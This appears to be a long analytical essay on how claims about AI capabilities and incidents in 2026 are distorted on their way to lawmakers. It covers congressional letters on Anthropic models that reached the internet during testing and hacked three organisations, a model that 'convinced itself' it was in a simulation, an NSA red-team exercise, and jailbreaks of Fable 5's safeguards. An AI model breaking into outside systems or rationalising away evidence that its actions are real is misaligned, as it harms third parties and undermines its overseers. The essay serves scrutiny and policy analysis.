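The word "Congress" in Stanciuc's headline makes the questions sound more official than they were. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatures and the one to Anthropic had 22, all from the minority party. As Stanciuc explains, minority members can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena, so neither company had to answer.

In their letter to Anthropic, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the same day, the members began by stating flatly that Anthropic's models had "hacked unsuspecting companies". They had good grounds, because Anthropic had already disclosed the unauthorised access. Later in the letter they wrote "If, indeed, AI models hacked into other firms", which treats an admitted fact as doubtful. Quoting only the later sentence could suggest that the break-ins were unconfirmed.

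The members also included several details that made the incidents sound less like an escape. Rozen (2026) left most of them out of *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, a Reuters report on the letters.

| Point | The letter to Anthropic | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| How the models reached the internet | A misunderstanding with a testing company left the test environment connected | They "escaped containment" |
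| What the testers had told them | They had no internet access | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards | The models ran without the standard public ones | Not mentioned |
| Testing company | Irregular, with questions about its monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Description of the models | They "hacked" three organisations | "Rogue" |

Reuters covered both companies in one short story, and its wording fits OpenAI's case better. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. Anthropic says its models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. They still broke into other organisations' systems, but they didn't have to escape their test environment first.

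The word "rogue" appears in the letter to Anthropic only in a footnote, as part of the web address of a Guardian article. Rozen also reports that the lawmakers cited a Reuters story about disconnected monitoring systems at OpenAI. A reader who saw both stories might think Congress had confirmed Reuters' reporting, when the lawmakers had only repeated it.

Irregular's role matters because it affects who should fix the problem. The members asked whether Anthropic had checked Irregular's test environment, why Irregular hadn't noticed the break-ins, and whether Anthropic had helped design the monitoring. Someone who reads a headline that names only Anthropic won't learn that other laboratories using the same contractor may face the same danger. But blaming only Irregular would also be wrong, because the models were Anthropic's and Anthropic described the misunderstanding as one between the two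 companies.

Whether "rogue" is fair depends largely on whether the models believed, wrongly, that the internet was simulated. Anthropic said they did, and so classified the incidents as operational failures, not alignment failures. In question 16, the members noted that the published evidence for this belief seemed to be the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had examined the models' internal activity, or rerun the tests under different conditions to see whether the models' behaviour changed.

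This is an unusually good question for a letter from Congress because it identifies the conclusion, the evidence for it and a known weakness in that evidence, then proposes a test that could prove the conclusion wrong. The black box problem was not solved in 2023, which makes the question much harder to answer.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and wrote that Anthropic had failed to answer most of the questions fully. The company hadn't released the logs or said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

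The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents, or about one in 47,000. But Casar asked which models, dates and kinds of test those runs covered, and without that information the rate means little. If most of the runs had no connection to the internet, they couldn't have produced a break-in, and including them makes the danger look smaller. The useful rate would count only runs in which the model could have reached a real system.

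Casar also quoted a passage from the reply in which Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had realised that publishing a software package "would be a real-world attack if its environment were real", and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar described this as a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion". His description omits that the conclusion was conditional. The model correctly worked out that publishing would be an attack if its environment were real, then wrongly decided that it was in a simulation. This is different from knowing that an attack is real and going ahead anyway. Casar's concern is still reasonable, because "convinced itself" suggests that the model may have favoured the answer that let it continue.

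Anthropic also said it had run follow-up experiments on what the models believed, but according to Casar it gave very little information about the results. It had agreed to an independent review by METR. Until findings from the experiments or the review are published, the word "rogue" goes beyond the evidence, and a phrase like "a configuration error" leaves out what the models did once they were online.

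### What companies leave out

A company can also mislead officials by saying nothing. Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September 2026 and didn't mention that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that the company told US officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post about them the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," an unnamed official told her.

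Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews, and that it was working with a federal task force on a process for reporting incidents. Curi also notes that AI companies don't find the administration's current process straightforward.

Both accounts could be true, since Amodei could have known in September that something had gone wrong even if the reviews didn't finish until October. The dispute depends on what Anthropic knew on the day of the gathering, which neither account establishes. Amodei had nothing to disclose if the company hadn't yet discovered the incidents. But if it had already confirmed them, the delay of nine days or more is hard to defend, because the agencies could have used that time to check their own systems.

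The most difficult case is one in which Anthropic had found signs of a problem but hadn't confirmed it. Early reports of security incidents are often wrong, and a chief executive who raises one in front of the president could cause needless alarm. But Anthropic could have privately told the affected agencies that it was reviewing possible incidents and didn't yet know how serious they were. Officials can act on a provisional warning if the company explains what is uncertain, whereas a company that waits for certainty leaves them believing there is nothing to worry about.

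The post's timing, on a Friday evening, added to the suspicion. Curi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often release bad news on Friday nights or publish important posts at weekends. Regulators wonder whether the companies are quietly correcting damaging stories before selling shares, or whether their teams don't know how Washington works.

Omissions also occur in testimony, where they are easier to check. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz reviewed a 2025 House hearing at which Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified. Mowshowitz complains that when a congresswoman asked about workers losing their jobs to automation, Clark talked about helping the workforce adjust and ignored a prediction by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Legislators who relied on Clark's answer would have underestimated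 how worried Amodei was.

Mowshowitz goes further and accuses Anthropic of deliberately hiding how bad things are. That is an inference about motive, and he acknowledges that Clark also said many helpful things. In one exchange, Clark corrected an exaggeration that flattered his company's product. When Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi suggested that Claude could read a year of somebody's diary and accurately predict what they had left out, Clark replied, "Sometimes that's accurate."

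### Complaints about mixed messages

By October 2026 lawmakers were complaining that AI executives alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Curi that they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI's value to the public. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said chief executives like Altman wanted the world to accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits.

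An executive can promise large benefits and warn of large dangers without contradiction. Amodei did both in his 2023 testimony, saying the benefits would be profound if people could reduce the risks. The message becomes mixed when listeners hear only one half, or when an executive stresses the benefits to investors and the dangers to senators. Lawmakers should be more concerned if a company gives different audiences different probabilities for the same event, because it has then misinformed at least one of them.

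Some of the complaints concerned policy. Anthropic had proposed a safety bill that would override state AI laws, though Curi writes that the company has broadly opposed overriding them. Anthropic's stated position was that it opposed this unless rigorous federal rules were in place, so the bill was consistent with that position if its rules were rigorous enough. But one of the company's senior policy officials then walked back parts of the bill, which gave lawmakers reason to be confused.

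Curi's full headline includes the words "please shut up", directed at AI executives, but nobody she quotes uses them. An executive who followed them literally would not have spoken about the government websites. The official who accused Anthropic of hiding the ball wanted to hear more from the company, and so did Casar. Their complaints are compatible with Moreno's if executives make fewer dramatic forecasts and report more of what their models have already done.

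## Two claims traced from hand to hand: the events of June 2026

Reports of what a model has done can lose their qualifications as easily as forecasts do. In June 2026 two such reports about Anthropic's models reached senators and cabinet members within days of each other. One was that Mythos had broken into the US government's classified systems. The other was that researchers had found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, the version of the Mythos 5 model that Anthropic had just released to the public with stronger safeguards.

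A reader can trace such a claim from the latest person to repeat it back through each source to someone who saw the test. At each step, it helps to write down who spoke, what they had seen, what they said and which details were lost.

### From the headline back to the test

On Sunday 21 June the news app Inshorts ran an item by Mishra (2026), *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*. The NSA is the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. The text below the headline has "almost all", but the headline omits "almost". Mishra credited The Economist and quoted General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

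But in a 14 June article about the government's dispute with Anthropic, The Economist quoted Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, rather than Rudd. Warner said he had heard the claim from Rudd. *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026) points out that this secondhand quotation was the only public basis for the story.

Warner had told an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so in hours instead of weeks. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association and three research organisations. None came from the NSA, so no witness could correct him. Anyone who wants to quote Warner can check his wording in the hearing video, which PBS posted with an article by Huamani (2026), *Senate Banking Committee holds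 hearing on artificial intelligence*.

Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* contains a longer version of the remark, in which Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic" and argues that voluntary testing won't be enough if the next company has a less ethical chief executive. He had been making this argument for at least eight days. FedScoop reported that on 3 June he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would endanger the banking system. The NSA story vividly illustrated his existing argument, which may have made him less likely to look for the story's qualifications.

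Rudd's exact words are not public. He is a career special-operations officer who had led the NSA only since March, so he probably relied on a summary from his staff.

The corrections began on 21 June, when Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, wrote on X that "it would be a mistake to read that literally", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. In his own judgement, the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he said he should have added caveats. In a later post, which a user copied to the forum Hacker News, he wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official said Rudd did use the "hours, not weeks" wording, but was describing a red-team exercise on internal networks.

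On 23 June a US official gave another account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

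| Who spoke, and when | What they had seen | What they said | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers, before 11 June | The exercise | Nothing in public | Unknown |
| Rudd to Warner, by 11 June | Probably a staff summary | Something that included "hours, not weeks" | Unknown |
| Warner, 11 June | Rudd's account | Mythos "broke into" almost all the systems | That this was an authorised test, and how far the model got |
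| The Economist, 14 June | Warner's remark | An accurate quotation | Nothing from the remark, but it added no caveats |
| Social media users, about 21 June | The quotation, or posts about it | "NSA confirms a breach" | Warner, who was the only public source |
| Joshi, from 21 June | First no new evidence, then an official's account | Don't take it literally; it was a red-team exercise | The official's name |

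The largest change came between the exercise and Warner's remark, before any journalist was involved. The Firefox tests of Mythos Preview had shown that finding a flaw differs from exploiting it. Rudd may have said "broke into" himself, or Warner may have heard "found ways into" and shortened it. Before Joshi's second post, a Hacker News user guessed from the quotation alone that Mythos had identified a potential vulnerability and that the other speakers had exaggerated it.

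### How firm is the correction?

Several retellings introduced new errors. Black & White Path's *NSA Director Claims Anthropic's Mythos Cracked Nearly All Classified Systems in Hours* described the open hearing as a closed-door briefing. Henderson's *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours* gave 11 June as the date of the exercise, but that was the date of Warner's remark.

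Other reports disagreed about which model was involved. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* named Mythos Preview, while Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* named Mythos 5. Mythos Preview, the older model, seems more likely, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was already using Mythos, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke. But the government had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, so the NSA could have had the newer model early.

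Warner certainly made the remark and attributed it to Rudd, but both the claim about the exercise and the correction rest on secondhand accounts. Warner spoke publicly under his own name, while the officials who contradicted him were anonymous and may have been the same person. The NSA declined to comment. An agency also has an obvious reason to play down a report that its secret networks are easy to enter.

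Even so, the correction is more believable than the literal claim. A red-team exercise fits what Axios and others had reported about the NSA's use of Mythos, and both official accounts agree that Mythos was fast. But the Associated Press's official said that finding vulnerabilities within hours didn't show Mythos could exploit them within hours, which leaves open whether it exploited them later. Nobody has said publicly how many systems were in the test, what access the model started with, or who would have needed weeks.

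Some corrections went too far the other way. Virtual Uncle suggested that the NSA had used replicas of its classified networks, which would make the result less worrying, but Joshi's official had spoken of internal networks. IBTimes UK's headline, *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, could leave readers thinking that nothing had happened. The report of an exercise with alarming results may well be true, even though the posts about an NSA breach were false.

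### The call from Amazon

The second claim moved faster. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its launch on 9 June, got past its safeguards, and obtained what the Wall Street Journal described as "information that could be used in cyberattacks" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the findings, and they encouraged him to speak to Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other laboratories.

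PixelMind AI, summarising Axios, dates that call to the evening of Thursday 11 June and adds that at least five other companies raised concerns that night or the next morning. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

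| Who spoke, and when | What they had seen | What they said | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers, by 11 June | Their own tests | They had got past Fable 5's safeguards | Unknown, because Amazon's report is not public |
| Jassy to Bessent, 11 June | His researchers' findings | There was a jailbreak, and all leading models were a concern | Unknown |
| Officials to Anthropic, 12 June | Warnings from Amazon and other companies | Patch or withdraw Fable 5 | Written evidence, according to Anthropic |
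| The Commerce Department, 12 June | The same warnings, and perhaps more | No foreign nationals may use either model | The specific concern, and Jassy's point about other companies |
| Anthropic, 12 June | A demonstration, and a report it believed was the basis of the order | The flaw was narrow and minor | How far British testers had got |
| Five senators, 4 August | Public accounts, and perhaps briefings | The concern was "a narrow jailbreak finding" | That "narrow" was Anthropic's description |

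The last row shows how one side's wording can enter the official record. In a letter reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), the senators wrote that the concern was "later described as" narrow, but didn't say who had described it that way. Anthropic had used that word repeatedly in June. The description may have been accurate, but a reader of the letter could easily take it for an independent finding.

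### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government has not published the order or its reasons, so its case is known only from officials' remarks and press reports. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version. He said the White House had asked Dario Amodei to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. By his account, officials tried a milder remedy before issuing the order.

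They also had reasons for haste. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's cyber skills, and several companies had raised concerns within a day. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at AISI, the UK government's testing institute, wrote on 9 June that within a few hours his team had found a jailbreak for the same safeguards that worked on single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether this influenced the order, but an official who knew of it would have had reason to doubt that the Amazon flaw was the only one. A serious attack would also be harder to recover from than a few weeks without a chatbot.

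In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only spoken evidence and that their letter contained no details of the concern. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It added that its testers and outside partners had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow flaw were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

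Anthropic had a great deal to lose, since it had filed papers for its share sale only days before. It wrote that it had reviewed a report it "believe[d]" was the basis of the order, but officials may have had other evidence. It also named AISI among its testers but left out Davies's post, which reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The post is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found one, but an official who heard only one of the two would have badly misjudged the safeguards.

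The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Axios' source at Anthropic said Amodei spoke to officials after they had told the company the export rules were coming. These accounts may describe the same few hours as Sacks's. Ninety minutes might be enough to withdraw a model but is hardly enough to fix and test its safeguards, so Anthropic could have taken the exchange as an ultimatum, though the White House took it as a refusal.

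The most important disagreement was over how much more an attacker could get from the jailbroken Fable 5 than from a rival model on sale that day. Testers could measure this. Anthropic said it had checked and found no difference for the material in the report, but it published no comparison. The government published nothing on the question either.

Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity specialists, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and they warned against taking the best tools away from defenders. The first argument weakens the second, because defenders lose less if comparable models are available. Both can hold if the Mythos models are somewhat better than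 their rivals, which is roughly what the public benchmarks for Mythos Preview had suggested. The signatories also had an interest in regaining access, since their field uses such tools.

The press coverage mixed up the two jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic had said the flaw found by the UK's AISI was minor, but Anthropic's published statement doesn't link the demonstration to AISI. Readers of that sentence would think Anthropic had dismissed AISI's jailbreak, which was the more serious of the two from what is publicly known.

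### How access came back

The order lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government allowed a defined group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. These dates come from the senators' letter, which describes a negotiation "outside of public view".

The terms are not public, so the end of the order doesn't show who was right. Anthropic may have fixed the flaw or agreed to new conditions, or the government may have decided that it had overreacted. On 26 June OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model after talks with the administration. That fits Jassy's view that the problem went beyond Anthropic, though it doesn't show that his call contributed to that decision.

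Meanwhile, the order cut off some of the people best placed to assess the danger. AISI lost access, according to Straight Arrow. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts lost it too. The agency's red teams had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, and Joshi's official said they no longer could.

### Was the NSA exercise the real reason?

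Warner made his remark on 11 June, and the order came the next day. When the remark went viral ten days later, many people connected the two. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* presented the exercise as helping to explain the ban, and Chomsky wrote that the tests had prompted it.

Virtual Uncle made the most developed argument for this, saying that such a drastic government measure would be better explained by a model that was too good at finding flaws than by a jailbreak, because a company could patch a jailbreak but not the model's skill. The order's scope gives this some support, since it also covered Mythos 5. That model was available only to vetted partners, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to restrict it.

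The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The date of Warner's remark isn't the date of the exercise, and Henderson's mistake makes the two events seem closer than anyone has shown them to be. The NSA had used Mythos since at least April. If its results caused the order, it is unclear why officials waited until three days after Fable 5's launch.

Sacks's account also counts against this theory. If the model's underlying ability had been the reason, a patch to Fable 5 would not have solved the problem, yet he said the White House had asked for one. The government then restored access within three weeks, and nobody has reported that Anthropic made the model less capable. Warner signed the August letter, which mentions the jailbreak as the stated concern but not the NSA exercise. He could have been protecting classified information, so the omission is weak evidence.

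A third explanation is foreign access. The CyberSec Guru relays press reports that US officials were alarmed when SK Telecom, a South Korean company they suspected of ties to China, gained access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. This would explain both the restriction on Mythos 5 and the focus on foreigners, which a jailbreak would not explain because it works just as well for Americans. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. The focus on foreigners may also reflect the legal power officials used more than what worried them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that Commerce probably used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials who wanted to stop a model quickly might have used that power whatever their reason.

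The jailbreak is therefore the best-supported trigger, and no public evidence shows that the NSA exercise caused the order. The exercise could still have contributed, because the danger of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do. Officials who had heard that Mythos found flaws in classified networks within hours would have taken Jassy's call more seriously. The letter to Anthropic apparently gave no specific reason, so it might not settle what triggered the order even if the government published it. Internal notes from 11 and 12 June would be more useful than the letter.

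### What officials could have asked in a day

If Jassy called on Thursday evening, officials had nearly 24 hours before the letter went out, which is too little time for a full evaluation but enough to get answers to most of these questions.

| Question | Who could have answered | What the answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts did the jailbreak take, and what did the model produce? | Amazon, in writing | Whether anyone else could check the claim |
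| Do other public models produce the same when asked directly? | Government testers, using Amazon's examples | Whether withdrawing Fable 5 would remove much danger |
| Does the jailbreak work for new flaws and complete attacks? | Government testers or AISI | Whether "narrow" was a fair description |
| Has anyone else used it? | Anthropic, from its logs | Whether an attack might already be under way |
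| What could Anthropic block by tomorrow? | Anthropic | Whether a patch would be enough |
| Who would lose access under the order? | Anthropic and the agencies using its models | Whether to exempt defenders and testers |

Answering the second question would probably have done the most to settle the dispute. If two rival models had produced the same material without a jailbreak, Anthropic's main argument would have been correct for the Amazon report. If they had failed, officials could have shown the company something more specific than a spoken warning. Either result would still have revealed little about what AISI had found, so the third question matters too.

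The fourth question was unusually easy to answer. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and the model had been out for only three days. The company should therefore have had records of nearly everything customers had done with the model, and could have searched them for the technique that night.

In August the senators asked how the administration would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a company can fix, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Each calls for a different response. Officials may have been right to act without knowing which one they faced, but they could have made the order temporary and set a deadline for testers to report. A restriction based on one day's evidence would then have ended unless better evidence supported it.

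Warner had less need to hurry, and as vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee he could have asked Rudd's office privately whether Mythos had entered the systems or only found flaws that might let it in. If the answer was classified, he could still have asked whether he was free to describe the event as an authorised test. If Rudd's office had confirmed the wording, he could have said, "In a test, it found weaknesses in our classified systems in hours," which would have supported his argument for mandatory testing almost as well.

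## Scoring claims afterwards: were policymakers told too much or too little?

Officials could contradict Senator Warner's remark about the NSA within two weeks because it concerned an exercise that had already taken place. Forecasts take longer to check, and by the time a forecast's deadline arrives, most people have forgotten its exact wording. Those who remember it tend to disagree about whether governments heard too much about AI or too little.

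In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a chapter on using language models in democratic debate, Sharoff (2026) warns that overclaiming creates unrealistic expectations and underclaiming risks missed opportunities. If a capability is dangerous, understating it can also leave a government too little time to prepare.

### How to score an old claim

Scoring a claim fairly requires its original wording. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that many AI chief executives expect a century's worth of progress in the next few years, and link to a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei. His prediction was about biology and medicine, and he counted the years from the arrival of "powerful AI". Someone who scored the shorter version in 2030 might mark him wrong about transport or housing, or start counting too early.

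The scorer also has to fix the deadline and the measure before looking at what happened. Take a forecast that AI would take over programming at Google by October 2026. An admirer of the forecaster could correctly say that AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, while a critic could just as correctly say that most code changes still needed human help.

Forecasts stated as probabilities need different treatment, since one outcome can't prove a 70% forecast wrong. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 95% scores 0.0025 and one who said 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't, they score 0.90 and 0.49. The extra confidence therefore worsens the score when it is wrong by much more than it improves the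 score when it is right. Words such as "may" or "a substantial risk", which Amodei used in his 2023 testimony about biological weapons, can't be scored this way unless the speaker supplies a number.

A wrong forecast is a different fault from a distorted report of one. Suppose the developer of Larch 3, a fictional model, predicts that by June its next model will take over a small, defended network in half its attempts, and a minister tells parliament that by June AI will be able to break into any company. If the new model succeeds in five attempts out of ten, the forecast was right, but the minister still misinformed parliament. If it never succeeds, the forecast was wrong, and even a minister who quoted it exactly would have passed on the error. Nobody can check the forecast until June, but anyone can compare the two statements on the day the minister speaks.

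Thais defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. By that definition, an unsupported claim is still hype even if it turns out to be true. That seems reasonable, but it means that showing a claim to be hype doesn't show that it overstated what the AI could do.

### The case that claims run too high

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the term AI itself as well as to the size of the claims. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it was a marketing term even when John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal in the 1950s, because it grouped diverse problems in a way that would appeal to a funder. It now covers chess programs, translation software, face matching and chatbots, and the single label suggests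 that one technology can do all of these things. In National Geographic, she said more bluntly that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

If Bender is right about the label "AI", a claim that begins "AI can now" is inflated whatever capability it names, because it credits a whole family of systems with what one of them did.

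Bender and Hanna criticize warnings about AI as well as promises. According to Eye magazine's review of their book *The AI Con*, they distinguish "AI boosters" from "AI doomers" and argue that the doomers add to the hype. They say doomers exaggerate the industry's importance and ignore the harm it already does to people and the planet. By this account, a senator alarmed by talk of AI-made weapons has heard a claim that helps promote the industry.

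Bender made a similar case about the events of 2026 in "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", an opinion piece with Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR. The Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), argues that the summer's announcements amounted to less once experts examined them. It attributes the hacking incidents to poor security and says the mathematical results were less new than they looked. Bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), leads with the argument that calling software "superintelligence" or a "rogue model" advertises it as superhuman while helping the company avoid answering for its own actions.

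The point about responsibility is strong, since the word "rogue" hides the human mistake that let Anthropic's models onto the internet. But while poor security explains how the models reached other organisations' systems, it doesn't show that they were weak once they got there.

The point about mathematics soon looked wrong. On 6 October, two weeks after the English version appeared, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new.

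Bender and Hanna have not softened their position since. According to the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, the 16 November 2026 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, voters had just rejected AI boosters and new data centres, and leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the tech industry and to "AI safety" "grifters".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower argument about AI's effects. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society and still count as "normal" in their sense. They contrast this view with treating AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They don't argue that the models are weak, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they tell readers who adopted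 their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they may not have understood it.

In their latest statement, written with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they call advanced AI a transformative technology and argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in capabilities will. Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take these bottlenecks seriously. They think many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously. An executive could therefore be right about a model's test score and still overstate to a senator what will follow from it.

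This position is hard to score. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. Because of that exception, a sudden change would end the forecast without refuting it, so scoring it would require Narayanan to say in advance what counts as a discontinuity. He also claims that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put us all out of work, which is easier to test because everyone would notice if it were false.

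### The case that claims run too low

In the Nation opinion piece *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson from that year's reports, concluding that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. Striking incidents are poor evidence for either side, because writers choose them for being striking.

An audit of academic research gives a more systematic reason to think that officials may hear too little. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), first posted in May and revised in September, compared the models that researchers test with the best ones available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, and found 112,303 papers on language models dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the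 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. To check the results, they coded a sample of the papers themselves.

They measured the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model it tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had recently been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the typical paper tested a model about nine months behind the best one available.

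The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the tests, so the audit used an assumed date of 180 days before publication for the rest. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers gave dates more often (28%) than coding researchers (5%). Assuming a full year's delay for the undated papers cut the overall median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84.

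The audit also checked what the papers told their readers.

| What the audit looked for | How often it found it |
|---|---|
| An abstract whose conclusion covers "AI" or language models as a class | 52.5% (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) |
| A full paper on a reasoning model that states whether reasoning was on | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| An abstract on a reasoning model that states this | 2.2% (23 of 1,044) |
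| A full paper on a model able to use tools that states whether it had any | 5.6% |

Settings like these can make a large difference to a result. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% at its best settings. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated how far that score would fall if they removed one advantage after another, including the newer model itself, and arrived at 9.9%. Only three of their nine steps rest on direct measurements from that test, so the 9.9% is a rough illustration.

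They also imagine how a claim could be distorted before it reaches an official. Researchers run a clinical study on GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. They conclude in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The researchers reported their result honestly and the newspaper followed the abstract, but an official who reads the headline in 2026 has evidence only about a cheap model from 2024.

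However, the 52.5% can include overstatements as well as understatements. An abstract that goes from one model's success to "AI outperforms doctors" generalises in the same way as the imagined study, but inflates the claim. The audit also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the best, as they might if sceptics preferred easy targets, and found no clear difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

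Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They reran none of the tests, so the audit doesn't show how many of the reported failures a current model would repeat. Their keyword search probably missed a large share of the relevant papers, and they didn't trace which papers reached a legislator. The audit is good evidence that much of the research an official might consult describes older models than the official would assume, but only indirect evidence that officials underrate AI.

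The audit compared each paper with the best public model, so an official who relied on these papers would be further behind the laboratories than the audit found. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have far stronger models than they have released, but outsiders can't say how many points this adds to the gap because the companies haven't published the scores.

### What the claims are for

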